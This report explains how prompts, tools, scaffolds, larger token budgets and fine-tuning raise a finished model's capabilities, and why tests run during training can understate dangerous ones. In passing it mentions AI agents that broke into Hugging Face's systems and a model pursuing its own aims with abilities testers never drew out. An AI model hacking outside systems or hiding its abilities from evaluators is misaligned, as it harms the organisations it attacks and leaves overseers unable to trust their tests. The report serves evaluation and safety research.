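# Capabilities unlocked after training, and how far they limit warnings from inside training runs

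## What can a developer learn while a model is still training?

An AI model's capabilities are the tasks it can complete, and they depend both on how a developer trained the model and on how people use it afterwards. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Even with the weights fixed, a better prompt, a web browser or more time to work can let the model complete tasks it used to fail. A short extra round of training, which changes the weights a little, can do the same. These techniques are called post-training enhancements when they cost a small fraction of what the main training cost.

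Post-training enhancements matter for AI safety because they come after the training run, so measurements taken during the run may miss dangerous capabilities they unlock. Some future model may be able to help a novice build a biological weapon, or break into well-defended computer networks unaided, and its developer would like to know this early. Training takes weeks or months, and the developer can measure the model throughout. If those measurements gave reliable warning, the developer could stop in time or prepare stronger safeguards.

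### From raw data to a finished model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, divides the making of an AI system into stages. The developer first collects and cleans the data, then pretrains the model on a huge amount of text, and often images and audio. The model learns to predict this data, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly whenever a prediction is wrong. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but tends to continue the user's text when the user wanted an answer. Some developers add a phase called mid-training, in which they train the model on data chosen to build particular skills such as mathematics and programming.

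Next, the developer post-trains the model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training process rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification.

Throughout both phases, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model, so engineers can ask it questions, run tests on it or resume training from it. A version of the model is finished when the developer stops changing its weights. The developer then builds a product around it, usually with a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and lets it act in a loop. These stages overlap, and developers often keep fine-tuning a model after release.

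### The signals from inside a run

An in-run signal is a measurement taken during training and used to judge a model's capability. The easiest to obtain is loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its data. Developers can forecast loss accurately. For GPT-4, OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to a set of smaller models. Here C is training compute, the amount of calculation used in training; a and b are fitted constants, with b negative so that loss falls as compute grows; and c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The smallest of those models had used about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run started, without using any partial results, and it closely matched the final loss.

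When loss follows its forecast, the developer can tell that training is going to plan, but can tell much less about which tasks the model has just learned. Average loss falls smoothly while individual tasks improve, stall or get worse, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) traces this partly to the averaging itself. In that paper, a neural network given the losses on individual tokens (words or pieces of words) beat the usual curves by 44% at predicting accuracy across 66 tasks. The token losses therefore contain some information about task performance that a single average loses.

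Researchers disagree about how well loss predicts task scores. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data on such predictions and found a close fit to a linear trend only 39% of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could alter the trend completely. However, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts accuracy directly from the pretraining budget, without using loss, and gets good results on several popular benchmarks. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this literature, notes that loss corresponds to capability as long as the pretraining data stays the same, even when the model's size or design changes. This condition may explain some of the disagreement, but it also limits what a developer can learn from loss during a run. The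 data changes when mid-training starts and again in developer post-training, and capability can change quickly at those points.

Benchmark scores of checkpoints are a more direct signal. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that an open model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, rose from 65.68 to 67.02 between two mid-training checkpoints. But a raw checkpoint may fail a question because it has not yet learned to answer in the expected form. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and web search, tries to avoid this problem by briefly fine-tuning a copy of each checkpoint on the same set of examples before scoring it. Between the end of general pretraining and the end of mid-training, the score on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 rose from 35.83% to 74.12%, and on the programming benchmark HumanEval+ from 43.29% to 73.78%. Individual benchmark scores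 did not rise at every checkpoint. The last checkpoint was also fine-tuned on the examples for three passes, compared with two for the earlier mid-training checkpoints, so a little of the final rise may come from the extra pass.

Such small choices also matter in reinforcement learning. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Hochlehnert and colleagues in which reasoning scores shifted with prompt format, text-generation settings and software configuration. The survey also cites Harmon and colleagues, who showed that a model's overall accuracy can hide the loss of answers it previously got right.

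Tests for dangerous capabilities come closest to measuring what a developer wants to know. A typical test gives the model a hacking exercise and the usual tools, then counts how often it breaks in. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, found that developers typically plan such tests during training and before and after deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) describes roughly this approach, with automated tests throughout training and on early post-trained checkpoints, then a final sweep on the launched model. OpenAI tried custom prompts and scaffolds where relevant, but still called the results a lower bound because further prompting or fine-tuning, longer attempts or a different scaffold could reveal more capability.

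Some researchers hope to find earlier signs in the model's internal computations, such as a structure that forms before the capability it supports. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews this work and finds that most of the evidence is retrospective. Researchers study the completed mechanism, learn what to look for, and trace it back through the saved checkpoints. A developer mid-run has no completed mechanism to study. Until someone uses these signals to predict a capability in advance and the prediction comes true, I would not count them as warnings.

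### The hope, and how it went with Astra

If capability rises smoothly within a run, a developer can test at intervals, see a capability threshold approaching and stop before the model reaches it. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which the developer has said it needs stronger safeguards. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains the reasoning behind this approach. After each test, the developer assumes that a certain amount of further training is safe, and it tests again before completing that amount. This works only if easier "precursor" skills appear before the dangerous ones, with a large enough gap between them to leave time to react. Developers call this gap a safety buffer.

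Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can count on a precursor capability appearing well before the dangerous one. The gap may be smaller than the developer thought, so that the dangerous capability appears between two tests. The two capabilities may also appear together, if the same underlying change produces both.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests fixed points at which a project would have to stop and decide whether to continue: before pretraining, between pretraining and post-training, before internal use, and before the model gets wider access to systems, data or computing power.

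The clearest case of a developer acting on such tests is OpenAI's Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that, after evaluating the unreleased model over the previous few days, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, among other ways. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that lacked stronger security controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this could be the first time a leading developer has committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

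Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and a hold on its largest planned run. The tests on Astra were one reason. Another was a July incident, not involving Astra, in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August under new security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded after further testing that Astra does meet the Critical threshold. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

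Testing a model that is still in development is valuable because the developer can slow down if the results are worrying. The hope was for a warning before the model reached the threshold, but in this case the warning came when the model may already have passed it. The tests still gave the developer time before release.

### The objection in premises

Astra's evaluators found a capability that was there to be found. The harder case is a checkpoint that passes its tests. The argument turns on elicitation, which means the effort to get a model to show the most it can do on a task, and it runs as follows:

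1. A test measures a checkpoint as the testers elicited it that day, with the prompts, tools, token budget (the amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt) and fine-tuning that they happened to use.
2. Later, other people will work on the same model, for longer and with techniques that may not exist at the time of the test.
3. Some of that work will get the same weights, or slightly altered ones, to complete tasks that the checkpoint failed.
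4. A checkpoint's score is therefore a lower bound on what people will make its weights do, and a score below a capability threshold does not show that the model will stay below it.

The opening premise is hard to dispute. Barnett and Thiergart add that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited a capability as well as anyone could. The rest of the argument depends on the size and timing of the gains from later work. A developer could allow for gains of a few per cent by leaving a modest margin and continuing, and for large but predictable gains by leaving a large margin. The objection is serious only if the gains are both large and hard to predict.

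A test result is a lower bound on capability only for the task and the weights tested. Success on the test may not carry over to the real job, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that results before deployment often seem to overstate a system's practical usefulness. A model can also lose some skills in further training as it gains others.

Who might elicit a model's abilities also matters. For misuse, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, testers have to elicit those abilities as well as the people who would attack with the model, which is difficult but gives testers a definite target. A model pursuing its own aims, however, might use abilities that no tester had managed to elicit.

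### Gains inside a run, and gains after it

The phrase "after training" covers two situations that affect the objection very differently. Developer post-training comes after pretraining, but it is still a training run with checkpoints. If a model becomes much better at hacking halfway through reinforcement learning, its developer has copies of the weights from before and after the change. The developer can test both, halt the run or go back to the earlier copy. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 was an intervention at this stage. Large gains from developer post-training are therefore a much bigger problem for someone who watches only pretraining than for someone who watches the whole process.

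When an outsider writes a better scaffold for a finished model, the weights don't change and no training run takes place, so the developer has no new loss curve or checkpoint to examine. If the outsider fine-tunes the model instead, there is a training run, but usually on a computer the developer can't access.

| Source of the gain | Changes the weights? | Can the developer watch a run? |
|---|---|---|
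| Pretraining, including mid-training | Yes | Yes |
| Developer post-training | Yes | Yes |
| Further training by the developer after release | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts, tools, scaffolds, larger token budgets | No | No, there is no run |
| Fine-tuning by outsiders | Yes | Only if it takes place on the developer's own service |

The table shows what a developer could watch, but developers may watch less than that. In 2026 a researcher at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued that outsiders should routinely examine checkpoints from developers' post-training. The developer could run the outsiders' tests and hand over the results, or give them direct access to the checkpoints. The proposal is about models that hide their aims, but tests for capabilities can also run alongside training, so they need not delay a release.

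### When testers see an earlier checkpoint

Outside testers have sometimes published results for a version of a model that its developer had already replaced with a later one, or soon would. In early 2025, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5, METR had seven days with an earlier checkpoint of the model and ran quick experiments using a scaffold optimised for o1, a different OpenAI model. METR estimated a time horizon of around 30 minutes, meaning that the model could complete tasks of about that length half the time. OpenAI shared some internal results that helped METR check its own, but OpenAI ran the final automated evaluations on the launched model. METR's estimate therefore left out the effects of any training after the checkpoint and any improvement from a scaffold built for GPT-4.5.

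The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has measured how much better a later checkpoint can perform. It tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on two simulations. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours, and "Cooling Tower" involves industrial control systems. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model averaged 22 steps per attempt on "The Last Ones" and finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, but could not finish "Cooling Tower". AISI then received a newer checkpoint. In May, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10.

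Ten attempts is a small sample. By an exact test, two equally good models would show a gap at least as large as 3 successes versus 6 in more than a third of such comparisons. The successes on "Cooling Tower" make luck a less likely explanation, and AISI treats the improvement as real, noting that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates.

This gain came from more training, not from a capability unlocked afterward. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt both times, but the May model had different weights. AISI does not describe what Anthropic did between the two checkpoints, but Anthropic could have followed the gain by testing checkpoints along the way. The April results do contain some evidence of capability that could be unlocked after training. The model was still making progress on "The Last Ones" when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and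 AISI expected it to get further with a larger budget and the same weights.

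## How can a finished model become more capable?

A model can become more capable without any change to its weights, because the weights are only part of what determines its output. A language model writes one token at a time and computes each one from its weights and all the text so far, both the user's and its own. This text is called the context. Someone who can't change the weights can still change the context, connect the output to other software, or run the model many times and keep the best result.

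*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts post-training enhancements into five groups: prompts, tools, scaffolds, ways of choosing among candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Larger token budgets are worth adding as a sixth, because a user can raise the budget without changing anything else. The groups overlap, since a scaffold usually contains prompts and tools, and some tools work well only after a little fine-tuning.

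### Prompts

A prompt changes only the model's context. One old technique is to put a few solved examples before the question. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text in keeping with what came before, so after several solved problems, the most likely continuation is another solution in the same form.

Step-by-step prompting, also called chain-of-thought prompting, adds written reasoning to the examples in a prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, eight such examples with reasoning raised the score of Google's largest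 PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9%.

Writing the steps down helps because the model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and once an intermediate result is in the context, the model can start from it. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that a network of fixed depth needs written steps to solve problems in which each stage depends on the one before.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether extra computation alone would improve the answers. They had LaMDA, another Google model, write a row of dots before answering. It scored 6.4% on GSM8K, compared with 6.5% when it answered directly and 14.3% when it wrote out its reasoning first. When it wrote the reasoning after the answer, it scored 6.1%. So the improvement depended on the content of the reasoning and on writing it before the answer.

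### Tools

A programmer can give a model a tool by defining a format for requests. When the model writes a request in that format, software runs the tool and pastes the result into the model's context. The weights stay the same, but the model now has information or an exact result that it might have got wrong by itself.

In a small-scale test, Wei and colleagues had a Python program redo the arithmetic in language models' written reasoning. On MAWPS, a set of easier maths problems, LaMDA's score rose from 57.9% to 69.3%. The largest PaLM model's score rose only from 93.3% to 93.5%, since it had few mistakes for a calculator to fix.

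A search engine supplies facts that are missing from a model's weights, including facts newer than its training data, but access alone may not be enough. Davidson and colleagues describe WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with a web browser. They also describe Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine and other tools. Toolformer improved on questions about facts, maths and dates, but not noticeably on translation, even though it had access to a translation system.

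Some tools make a new kind of task possible. In one project that Davidson and colleagues review, researchers connected GPT-4 to web search, code execution, equipment manuals and a robot that handles liquids. Given a one-line request, this system could plan a chemical synthesis, write the code for the robot and notice errors in that code. A language model without tools can't do any laboratory work, so there was no earlier score to compare with the system's performance.

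### Scaffolds and longer runs

Most scaffolds are built around a loop. The software sends the model the goal and a record of what has happened so far, and the model replies with its next action. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the record and starts again. This lets the model see an error message and fix its mistake, which it could not do if it had to write the whole solution in one go. Reflexion, one of the early scaffolds that Davidson and colleagues review, also had GPT-4 write down what it could have done better, and included those notes in the next attempt.

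Modern scaffolds also include memory, prewritten instructions for particular jobs, calls to other models, and rounds of self-criticism, according to Gundlach, Brown and colleagues. Memory can be as simple as a folder of files. Voyager, a 2023 scaffold for the game Minecraft, saved the code for each skill GPT-4 worked out, so that harder skills could build on it later. Sub-agents are copies of the model, or other models, that each take part of the job. Each has its own context and returns only its result, which leaves more room in the main model's context.

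A model's context has a maximum length. When it is nearly full, many scaffolds use compaction, in which the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. This lets a job run far beyond the length of one context, although the model may lose any detail that the summary left out.

A larger token budget lets the model reason more before each action, try more approaches and recover from more mistakes. This helps if the model was still making progress when the old budget ran out, but does little if it was repeating the same steps. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that several of the record scores of late 2024 benefited from better scaffolds and more computation per problem.

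### A small gain per step can look like a new capability

Long tasks magnify small improvements. If a task has t steps, the model completes each step with probability p, and a single error ruins the attempt, then the chance of success is p^t. With 50 steps, raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the chance of success from about 8% to about 61%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to ask how long a task a model can complete at a chosen success rate s. The answer is H = ln(s)/ln(p), rounded up. For a success rate of one half, this gives:

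| Reliability per step | Success on 50 steps | Length at which success falls to about half |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 steps |

A better prompt might raise a model's reliability on each step of a long task from 95% to 99%. Evaluators who score single steps will see a small improvement, but those who record only whether the model finished can see it go from almost always failing the task to usually succeeding.

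A scaffold can have the same effect without making the model any better at a single step. Suppose the model that is right 95% of the time runs inside software that detects every failed step and allows one retry. If the retry is as likely to succeed as the first try, reliability per step rises to 1 − 0.05², or 99.75%, and the 50-step task succeeds 88% of the time. If the software detects only 80% of failed steps, the task succeeds about 55% of the time.

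The basic formula assumes that steps are independent, that reliability stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a list of words with a number for each, naming one word per turn, and having the model keep a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Without written reasoning, even the best of them had less than a 50% chance of still being correct by turn 15. Reliability fell as the task went on, partly because earlier errors led to new ones. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes of their own. For these models, applying the formula to first-turn reliability greatly overestimates the chance of still being correct after many turns.

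Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem with earlier mistakes. Reasoning also let them complete more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at even four steps, while R1, the reasoning model built from it, could complete over 100.

The formula can also be too pessimistic, because on many real tasks a model can notice an error and go back and fix it. It is misleading, too, when one step is much harder than the rest. If a hacking task depends on finding one obscure flaw, and the model finds it 10% of the time, greater reliability on the other steps can't raise its success rate above 10%.

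### One success in a hundred attempts

A user can have the model make more attempts instead of improving each one. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is right is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. To benefit, the user needs a checker that recognises the right answer.

The assumptions of independent attempts and a reliable checker can both fail badly. An average success rate of 2% might mean that the model has a 2% chance on every problem, or that it always solves one problem in fifty and never solves the others. In the second case, 100 attempts are no better than one.

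Real results lie in between. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had an open model attempt to fix real software faults. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each, and 56% with 250 attempts each. If every attempt had an independent 15.9% chance of success, 250 attempts per fault would have fixed practically all of them, so the model evidently had almost no chance on many of the faults.

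Now suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts about 2 right answers and 5 wrong ones. A user who submits the first accepted answer is right about 29% of the time, which is much better than 2% but far below 87%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) recommends remeasuring a checker's error rate whenever the model producing the answers changes, since a stronger model may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

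Without a checker, a user can take the model's most common answer across several attempts. This works if right answers agree and wrong ones vary, but fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. The same paper warns against assuming that a majority of AI judges will reach the right answer. Another option is to train a checker. Davidson and colleagues describe a project that fine-tuned a model on attempted solutions to 7,500 maths problems, so that it could estimate whether a new solution was correct and pick the best of 100 solutions.

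How much repeated attempts add to a dangerous capability therefore depends on the kind of danger. In hacking, the target's response often shows whether an attempt worked, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. But failed attempts may alert the defenders, making later ones less likely to succeed. Someone trying to make a biological weapon might need weeks of laboratory work to check a single answer.

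### Fine-tuning the finished weights

Fine-tuning changes the weights slightly, usually with a small, specialised dataset, and leaves the model's design and most of what it learned in pretraining unchanged. Afterwards, the model may use a tool correctly, follow instructions or reason in a certain way without a special prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% as much computation as pretraining.

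The training data can come from experts, from a stronger model or from the model itself. In one method, a model writes programming puzzles and solutions, software runs the solutions to see which are correct, and the model trains on the correct ones. A model that succeeds only occasionally can learn from its own successes in this way to succeed regularly. The user runs the many attempts once, during training, and doesn't have to repeat them for every new problem.

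### Was the ability there all along?

Some of these techniques elicit an ability, which means the weights already held what the task needed, while others add an ability by supplying something the weights lacked.

| Technique | What comes from outside the model | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, step-by-step prompts | Very little | Elicits |
| Solved examples | A format, sometimes a new method | Mostly elicits |
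| Search | Facts | Adds |
| Code execution, laboratory equipment | Exact calculation, physical action | Adds |
| Memory, sub-agents, compaction | Storage and organisation | Some of both |
| Many attempts | The checker's verdict | Elicits |
| Larger token budget | More time | Elicits |
| Fine-tuning | New training | Either |

The two are hard to tell apart. A search engine adds facts, but only a model that knows what to search for can use it. Fine-tuning is even harder to classify, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek trained it from the V3 base model using only reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers in the right format. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and to 86.7% with majority voting.

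R1-Zero received no worked solutions during this reinforcement learning and could learn only from answers it had produced itself. This suggests that the base model could already reason well occasionally and that the training made it do so more often. But a long training run can also build one improvement on another until the model does things that the base model would almost never have done. Sampling the base model many times is a rough test of whether an ability was latent. That label is fair if the base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, but it means very little if the model needs a million attempts, and some of those successes may be lucky guesses.

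The distinction matters for a warning because it determines whether a test could have found the capability. If later work only elicited an ability, the checkpoint already had it, and better testers might have found it. Wei and colleagues found a small example when they tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them tried their best but couldn't write a step-by-step prompt that worked. A third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly. If only the first two had tested the model, they would have reported that it couldn't reverse a list.

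If an ability depends on a tool added after training, more effort on the bare checkpoint would not have revealed it. The testers would have needed the tool or a good guess at what it would make possible. They can include existing tools, such as web browsers, in the test, but not a database or a piece of laboratory software that someone builds two years later. The difference between elicitation and additions matters to developers because more careful testing can reduce the surprise from elicitation, while anticipating the effect of additions requires a forecast of what other people will build.

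### Techniques that need a strong enough model

Some techniques do nothing for a weak model and a great deal for a strong one. Step-by-step prompting in 2022 is the best-known case. These are the GSM8K scores that Wei and colleagues report for three sizes of PaLM, measured in parameters, the numbers that make up the weights:

| Parameters | Bare answers | Step-by-step prompting |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
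| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Small models could imitate the style of the worked examples, but their steps were fluent but illogical. The earlier formula helps explain this. Until each step is fairly reliable, writing out the steps just gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it gets the whole chain right only 3% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds 59% of the time.

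Other techniques start to help at very different model sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) found that writing out the working of an eight-digit addition started to help at 40 million parameters, and the bare instruction to think step by step at 175 billion. Fine-tuning on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse, and helped at about 68 billion. These sizes aren't fixed. Another group soon got instruction fine-tuning to work on smaller models of a different design, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the size needed for step-by-step reasoning keeps shrinking as developers fine-tune models for it.

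A tester could be misled if she tries a technique on an early checkpoint, sees no benefit and drops it from her tests. By the end of training, the model may be strong enough to use the technique, but the tests no longer include it. The evidence for this is indirect, because the PaLM figures compare models of different sizes trained on the same amount of text, while a checkpoint and the finished model are the same size. But further training also makes a model's steps more reliable, so the same thing could plausibly happen within a run. The risk should be greatest for early checkpoints and small for one taken just before the end.

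Finer measurements might give some warning of new capabilities. In six of the tasks in the emergent-abilities paper, small models scored near chance, but their loss on the correct answers was already improving with size. However, the researchers could not use this improvement to predict the size at which scores would rise sharply.

### What became of step-by-step prompting

In 2022, users prompted finished models to reason step by step. Developers have since trained models to do this. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek made the released version of R1. The company first trained a model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model on more examples, and applied reinforcement learning again. The resulting model reasons at length without a special prompt.

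Asking a model to think step by step now helps much less if the model has built-in reasoning. For *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked models graduate-level science questions 25 times each. The prompt improved the average results of two OpenAI reasoning models by about 3% and lowered those of Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 by 3.3%, while answers took 20–80% longer. Two models without built-in reasoning, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, gained 13.5% and 11.7% over answering directly. In *Reasoning best practices*, OpenAI tells users that such prompts are unnecessary for its reasoning models and can sometimes hinder them.

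Worked examples can do more damage. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, found that Mathstral, a small model specialised in mathematics, scored 83.8% on GSM8K when it saw only the question. Its best score with human-written worked examples was 74.2%. The researchers suggest that copying someone else's style distracts the model from the problem. They tested only three small models on one benchmark, but a tester who still uses the standard prompt of 2022 may underestimate a newer model.

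Scoring can also make a model look less capable than it is. In the same experiments, a Qwen model that saw one worked example scored 3.0% when software looked for the answer in a set format, and 86.9% when the researchers had the model restate its final answer as a number.

The same prompt or scaffold can help one model and hurt another. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% at one level of a spatial reasoning test but lowered a small Qwen model's score by 15.6 points at the same level. At the hardest level, many models used up their token budget on reasoning and failed to finish an answer in the required format. On GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, Gundlach and colleagues found that switching from a general scaffold to a specialised one raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

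Moving step-by-step reasoning into training also let developers see the gain during the run. Users discovered step-by-step prompting after the PaLM and GPT-3 runs were over, so the gain came too late to appear in them. While DeepSeek was training R1-Zero, it could watch the model's answers grow longer and its scores rise. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that scaffolds may also move into training, because a company such as Anthropic can train its Claude models inside Claude Code, its own programming scaffold. Tests during training would then measure the gain from that scaffold as well.

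## How much do scaffolds, tools and longer runs add?

Researchers who change only the software and budget around a model, not its weights, have measured gains ranging from undetectable to more than 80 percentage points. Both extremes come from strong, recent models. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline, because a good scaffold shows a larger gain over one that handicaps the model than over one that already works well. The kind of task and the way the developer trained the model also matter.

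### Large gains from better scaffolds

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks two records over time on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software that models have to fix. It compares the best score by any model in ReAct, a minimal scaffold that is little more than a loop, with the best score in any scaffold built by outsiders. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. (This could mean 40 percentage points or two-fifths of the lower score, which would be a much smaller gain.) Historically, a new model in ReAct did not catch up with the previous generation's best agent, so by this measure a good scaffold was worth at least one generation of models.

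These are record scores, though, and nobody ran the scaffolds under matched conditions. Many people built scaffolds for this well-known public benchmark, and the highest of many scores partly reflects luck and tuning. The gap between the two lines has since narrowed. AISI can't tell whether scaffolds have become less useful, scores are nearing the benchmark's ceiling, or builders haven't yet adapted their scaffolds to the newest models.

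A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, which require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. One scaffold was ReAct. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. The third had the model write a plan and then carry it out in a fresh context. Each model had three attempts at each question. On the harder of the two levels, the gaps between the best and worst scaffold were as follows, in percentage points:

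| Model | Crashed runs count as failures | Without runs hit by a software fault |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

Opus 4.7 has the largest gap, scoring 84% in the best scaffold and 56% in ReAct. The gap halves if crashed runs count as failures. The crashes came from an error code that Anthropic's software library couldn't read, and they affected the two structured scaffolds most. Counting them as failures lowers a scaffold's score because of a bug in other software, but excluding them inflates the score if they happened mostly on hard questions.

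The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a full web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so the 28 points reflect both the loop and the tools. The tools may well account for most of the 28 points, because the two structured scaffolds shared the same tools and helped Opus by nearly the same amount. With identical tools, Gemini scored 86.0% when it planned first and 75.2% with the planner, actor and rater, so structure alone made a difference of about 11 points.

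Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to control costs. A model that can reason at length before acting may do much of its own planning, so the experiment probably overstates how much a planning scaffold would add in normal use.

Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The three Claude models fitted this prediction on the easier questions once the faulty runs were excluded, with the gap shrinking from 25 points for the weakest model to 13 for the middle one and 3 for the strongest. But on the harder questions, the strongest model had the largest gap.

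Changing the scaffold can also make the same result much cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which records accuracy and cost for 18 models and typically runs each in both a general-purpose scaffold and one made for the benchmark. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, switching scaffolds sometimes gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving matches roughly two years of progress. It also lets someone with a fixed budget make about a hundred attempts instead of one.

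The hundredfold saving is an extreme case, and it depends on using HAL's general-purpose scaffold as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues note that many of the scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. They also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did, after controlling for cost and benchmark. But they call the analysis a first pass, and most of the scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate the scaffold's effect from the benchmark's.

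### Longer runs

Evaluators usually stop a model after a set number of tokens or actions. In late 2025, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, raised those limits on part of their private cyber tests. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used compaction or something similar. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less, and many levelled off quickly.

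AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. If S is the success rate and T the number of tokens, then S ≈ a + b·log₂T, where b is the gain from each doubling. AISI gives the example of an imaginary model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That budget increase is about 4.6 doublings, so b would be about 5.4 percentage points, and another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. The most expensive run in AISI's tests cost just under $60. At the same price per token, a run 25 times as long would cost about $1,500. That would be expensive for an evaluator who needs hundreds of runs, but an attacker needs only one success and could easily pay it.

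The straight line must end by the time the success rate reaches 100%, and for many tasks it bends much earlier. Irregular tracks the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This first falls as the budget grows, because short runs rarely succeed, then rises as more of the money goes to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. The study doesn't show exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model, and it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely. Five separate attempts of 10 million tokens each might also have solved some of the tasks that AISI counts as solved late.

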